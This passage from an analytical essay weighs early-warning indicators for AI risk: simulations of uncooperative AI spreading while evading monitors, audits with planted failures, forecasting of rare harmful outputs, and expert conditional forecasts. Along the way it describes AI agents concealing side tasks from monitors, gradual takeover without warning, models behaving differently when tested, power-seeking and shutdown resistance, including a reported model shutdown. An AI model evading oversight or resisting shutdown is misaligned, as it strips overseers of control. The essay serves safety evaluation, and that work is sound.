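Even so, the readings would seldom change a decision. If there is no alarm at parity, the chance of a bad ending is still 40%. By the break-even rule, anyone who considers a miss more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore take precautions whatever the reading. For the later reading, the threshold is 3.8 times. The indicator therefore matters mainly for precautions that are nearly as bad as the outcome they are meant to prevent.

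That conclusion depends on 65% of the worlds ending badly, and this base rate comes from EleutherAI's choice of parameter ranges. For example, 18% of the draws have leakage rates between 22% and 95%, to represent futures in which cooperative AI is very hard to build. If 5% of worlds ended badly and the indicator kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, about 94% of alarms at parity would be false, instead of 29%. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary over time in another test, the share of worlds that ended well fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%.

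### Accuracy against time

At EleutherAI's central growth rate, AI labour takes about a year to go from parity to five times human labour, so waiting for the better reading shortens the lead time by about a year.

Some of the simulated worlds don't leave that much time. Among those that end with an uncooperative share above 20%, the fastest quarter cross 20% within about five months of parity, by which time AI labour is roughly twice human labour. The later reading comes about seven months after that. The median world crosses about 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is ten times human labour, which is five months after the later reading.

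For a response that takes five months, the reading at parity therefore comes early enough in about 75% of these worlds, and the later reading in about 50%. Misses reduce both figures. But even if all the misses at parity fell in worlds with enough time to respond, the earlier reading's useful hit rate would still be about 60%, so it would be more useful than the later reading despite being less accurate.

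A regulator could use both by starting preparations after an alarm at parity and deciding a year later whether to continue. The lead times would be shorter if the target event were defined as crossing EleutherAI's 10% threshold for a bad ending.

### What a low reading can't show

A high reading is more informative than a low one. If monitors observe misbehaviour in 20% of cases, the true share is above 10%. By parity, a third of the simulated paths differ from every good path by more than one percentage point. But EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every good path it found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two points of it indefinitely.

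The speed of the change also affects whether there is a visible warning. In one illustration, a sudden increase in leakage causes a visible rise in observed misbehaviour, because the new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways to avoid detection. In another, the uncooperative share is already close to 40% today, but monitoring covers only 7% of it, so the observed rate looks normal. That scenario leads gradually to an almost complete takeover with no obvious warning. EleutherAI considers coverage that low implausible and uses it only for comparison.

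Several important parameters have little evidence behind them. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as good at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but has no strong reason to choose a factor of two over a factor of ten. It keeps leakage constant as AI systems become more capable. It also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, although most of it isn't today. If only a tenth of it self-propagates, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

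Retrospective audits could replace one of these guesses with a measurement. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks when the model was new, and later audits of the same model on the same kinds of task, using newer methods, found 3.5%, 4.5%, 4.9% and 5%. If even newer methods found nothing more, the true rate would be about 5%, and the original audit would have caught half of it. Analysts would get this estimate of the audit's hit rate only after a delay, but it would be based on real behaviour.

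In Anthropic's published evaluations, newer audits tend to give the same model worse scores, which is the first half of this pattern. The scores are ratings from 1 to 10, so they don't directly measure how often a model misbehaves. They do show that an analyst comparing a future model with today's has to use the same audit for both. Otherwise a better audit could set off an alarm even if the future model behaved no worse.

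### Simulated hospital agents

The same indicator can also behave differently in organisations of different sizes. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, simulated AI agents in three imaginary healthcare organisations over six months. The small one started with 4 agents, the medium one with 10 and the large one with 22, and all three added more each month. The agents did tasks such as scheduling patients and watching for signs of sepsis.

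Prakash and colleagues tested two indicators in simulations without central oversight: the share of agents with no active owner and the share operating outside their approved settings. The table shows how strongly each indicator correlated with the incident rate one month later.

| Organisation | Agents without an owner | Agents outside approved settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |
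| **Medium** | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| **Large** | About −0.5 | About −0.5 |

In the large organisation, higher indicator readings were followed by fewer incidents. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the incident rate had levelled off while the indicators kept rising. An alarm threshold taken from the medium organisation would therefore have been misleading in the large one.

The positive correlations are also weak evidence of early warning. In the simulation, record-keeping and ownership get worse over time without oversight. Any two quantities that both rise for six months will correlate at a lag of one month, whether or not one helps to predict the other. A better test would check whether a reading that was unusually high for its month came before an unusually high number of incidents. Prakash and colleagues also assumed all the event probabilities, such as an 8% monthly chance that an agent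 drifts from its approved role, because no real data existed.

### Planted failures

Researchers can also test audits on real AI models by deliberately training a model to have a known fault, called a planted failure. As with artificial outbreaks in disease surveillance, the researchers know exactly which cases the audit should catch.

A fair test also needs models without the fault, and the auditors must not know which are which. Suppose they examine 20 faulty models and 20 clean ones, and flag 16 of the faulty ones and 3 of the clean ones. The hit rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 15% and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.19. If one model in 100 had such a fault in practice, about 95% of the flagged models would be clean. A test that used only faulty models could not measure the false-alarm rate, and auditors who knew that every model had a fault would keep searching until they found something.

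If researchers train the same fault into 20 copies of one model, the copies count as little more than one test, as with crises that share a common shock.

The score also depends on what the auditors can see. EleutherAI cites tests in which AI agents concealed side tasks and monitors caught about 30% to 90% of them, depending on whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, use extra computing power or ask follow-up questions. An audit that scores well with full access may do much worse for an outside inspector who sees only the model's answers.

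A planted fault is present from the start, so the basic test gives no lead time. Researchers could estimate lead time by planting the same fault at different strengths. Suppose an audit reliably detects a fault that affects 1% of tasks but misses it at lower rates. If a naturally occurring fault of this kind doubled in frequency every four months and became dangerous at 8%, the audit would give a year's warning. The doubling time would have to come from other evidence.

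The score may not apply to natural faults. A fault that researchers train directly into a model may be cruder and easier to find than one that develops as a side effect of ordinary training. But it may be harder to find if the researchers train the model to hide it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some faults are already present but too rare to show up in a test. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

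Their method relies on the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. For each query, they estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous queries. With *p* for the probability, they convert it into a score,

score = −ln(−ln *p*),

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

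For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. On the straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to −2.25 and then about −1.69. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst of 10,000 to have about a 1 in 180 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 50 chance.

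Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a standard distribution to all the scores.

| | Main method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| **Average error, in powers of ten** | 1.7 | 2.4 |
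| **Forecasts that were too low** | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts that are too low matter most for an early warning, because they make a model look safer than it is. The main method cut the share of these forecasts by more than half. Overall, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, that share was 86%.

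They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They made 100,000 variations of the instructions that set up the model's role, such as a medical or sales assistant. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad choice was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But the error was 14 points, compared with 18, when no instruction in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

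These figures aren't equivalent to a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would produce the behaviour in more than half of its answers. This overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were misses.

The lead time depends on how heavily people use the model. A forecast for 100,000 queries covers about three months if a service receives 1,000 relevant queries a day, but only one day if it receives 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during use to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk.

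The method assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model would break this assumption, and so would a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test. The experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, so a developer would have to trust the straight line well beyond the tested range. The models dated from 2024, and answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can act.

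### Canaries on a causal map

When neither simulations nor tests can represent the target event, researchers can ask experts which developments would come before it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose these developments, called canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Experts list milestones on the way to the advance, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it or if it is a bottleneck that progress has to pass through.

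These two kinds of canary should score differently. If every route to the event passes through a bottleneck, the bottleneck comes before every event, so its hit rate is 100%, though it may still raise many false alarms. A milestone with many outgoing arrows can miss events, because progress may take another route.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what prevented AI from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They drew the map themselves and identified three candidate indicators: flexible memory (storing, recognising and reusing knowledge), forming abstract representations whose parts can be recombined, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions.

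None of the three has a threshold. Two analysts could easily disagree by years about when AI achieved flexible memory, and the lead time would change by the same amount. The map also contains no probabilities, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from it. Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low bar for choosing canaries, because they think monitoring a few false ones is better than missing a major change. They acknowledge that a canary may give very little warning if progress speeds up after it, and suggest adding timing estimates to future maps.

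### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the missing probabilities. Interviewers asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three highly skilled general forecasters, which events would most change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, defined as AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

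Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if the event did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move the forecast. A question has a low value if the event would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the maximum possible value.

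| Event | Source of question | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| **AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective** | Interviews | 6.34% |
| **AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or access to services** | Interviews | 3.55% |
| **Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI** | Interviews | 1.59% |
| **AI reaches parity with human intelligence** | Forecasting platform | 0.14% |

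Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the difference was larger but not statistically significant.

The third event in the table is the closest to the incidents of 2026. It requires a developer to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after the AI does something like hacking or acquiring significant resources. OpenAI's shutdown of its research model in July 2026 might come close to qualifying, depending partly on what counts towards the cost.

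### From forecasts to a noise-to-signal ratio

An analyst can convert such forecasts into the same scores that economists calculate from past crises. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 17%, the average among the study's experts. The other figures are invented. The forecaster gives event A a 20% chance of happening, and would raise the extinction forecast to 37% if it did and lower it to 12% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.20 × 37% + 0.80 × 12% = 17%.

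The chance that both event A and extinction happen is 0.20 × 0.37, or 7.4%. Dividing by the 17% risk of extinction gives an expected hit rate of 44%. The chance that event A happens without extinction is 0.20 × 0.63, or 12.6%, and dividing by 83% gives an expected false-alarm rate of 15%. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore 0.35. The odds formula gives the same answer more quickly: event A raises the odds of extinction from 17:83 to 37:63, and dividing the first odds by the second gives 0.35.

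Now suppose event B has only a 2% chance of happening but would raise the forecast to 60%.

| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the event** | 20% | 2% |
| **Risk of extinction if it happens** | 37% | 60% |
| **Expected hit rate** | 44% | 7% |
| **Expected false-alarm rate** | 15% | 1% |
| **Noise-to-signal ratio** | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| **Expected change in the forecast, in percentage points** | 8 | 1.7 |

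Event B has the better noise-to-signal ratio, but the forecaster expects it to come before only 7% of extinctions. The ratio favours rare signals here, just as it favours very strict thresholds for economic indicators. The last row, a simple version of value of information, ranks event A first.

The forecasts don't include lead time. If a question covers everything up to 2050, the event might happen in 2027 or 2049, and extinction could follow a month or 50 years later. To calculate a useful hit rate, the analyst would also have to ask how much time the forecaster expects between the event and extinction.

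### Scores made of beliefs

These scores measure forecasters' beliefs about an indicator, which may differ from how well it works. If the 37% is wrong, so are the hit rate and everything else in the table. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a related study by the same institute, found that people worried about AI and sceptics generally considered different questions informative. The worried group's top questions tended to be about whether researchers can make AI reliably follow human intentions, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* explains that asking many conditional questions is a way to compare people's models of the world.

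But people can disagree about the risk and still agree about the indicator. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 2.8% after event A has the same noise-to-signal ratio, 0.35, as the forecaster who would go from 17% to 37%. The event would have a much lower value of information for the sceptic, because the sceptic's forecast moves by so few points. An analyst who compares only value of information could therefore mistake a disagreement about the risk for one about the indicator.

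The forecasts may also combine the danger an event signals with the expected response to it. If a forecaster expects governments to react strongly to event A, their forecast of extinction given A might stay at 17%. The ratio would then be 1, as if A were worthless as a warning. Interviewers could avoid this by asking for a second forecast that assumes no special response.

The best reply to the objection is that people can check some of the forecasts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of forecasting questions, includes four of the most informative indicators and collects forecasts of extinction conditional on each. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as answers arrive from 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. This would test how well forecasters predict the indicators and their own reactions, but not whether the indicators predict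 extinction.

A nearer-term target event would allow a fuller test of expert estimates. Experts could estimate the chance that an AI system will resist shutdown for 24 hours within a year, with and without an alarm from a specified indicator. After enough years and enough developers, analysts could compare those estimates with how often such resistance occurred. Until then, they can treat an elicited hit rate as a prior. If an analyst gives the 44% hit rate for event A as much weight as ten observed events, two real events that the indicator signalled would raise the estimate to 53%.

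The existing rankings are also uncertain because only eight forecasters answered most of the questions, often very quickly. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the tasks were unusually difficult. All the participants were either worried experts or relatively sceptical forecasters, so the study can't show whether the two groups differed because of their expertise or because of their views on the risk.
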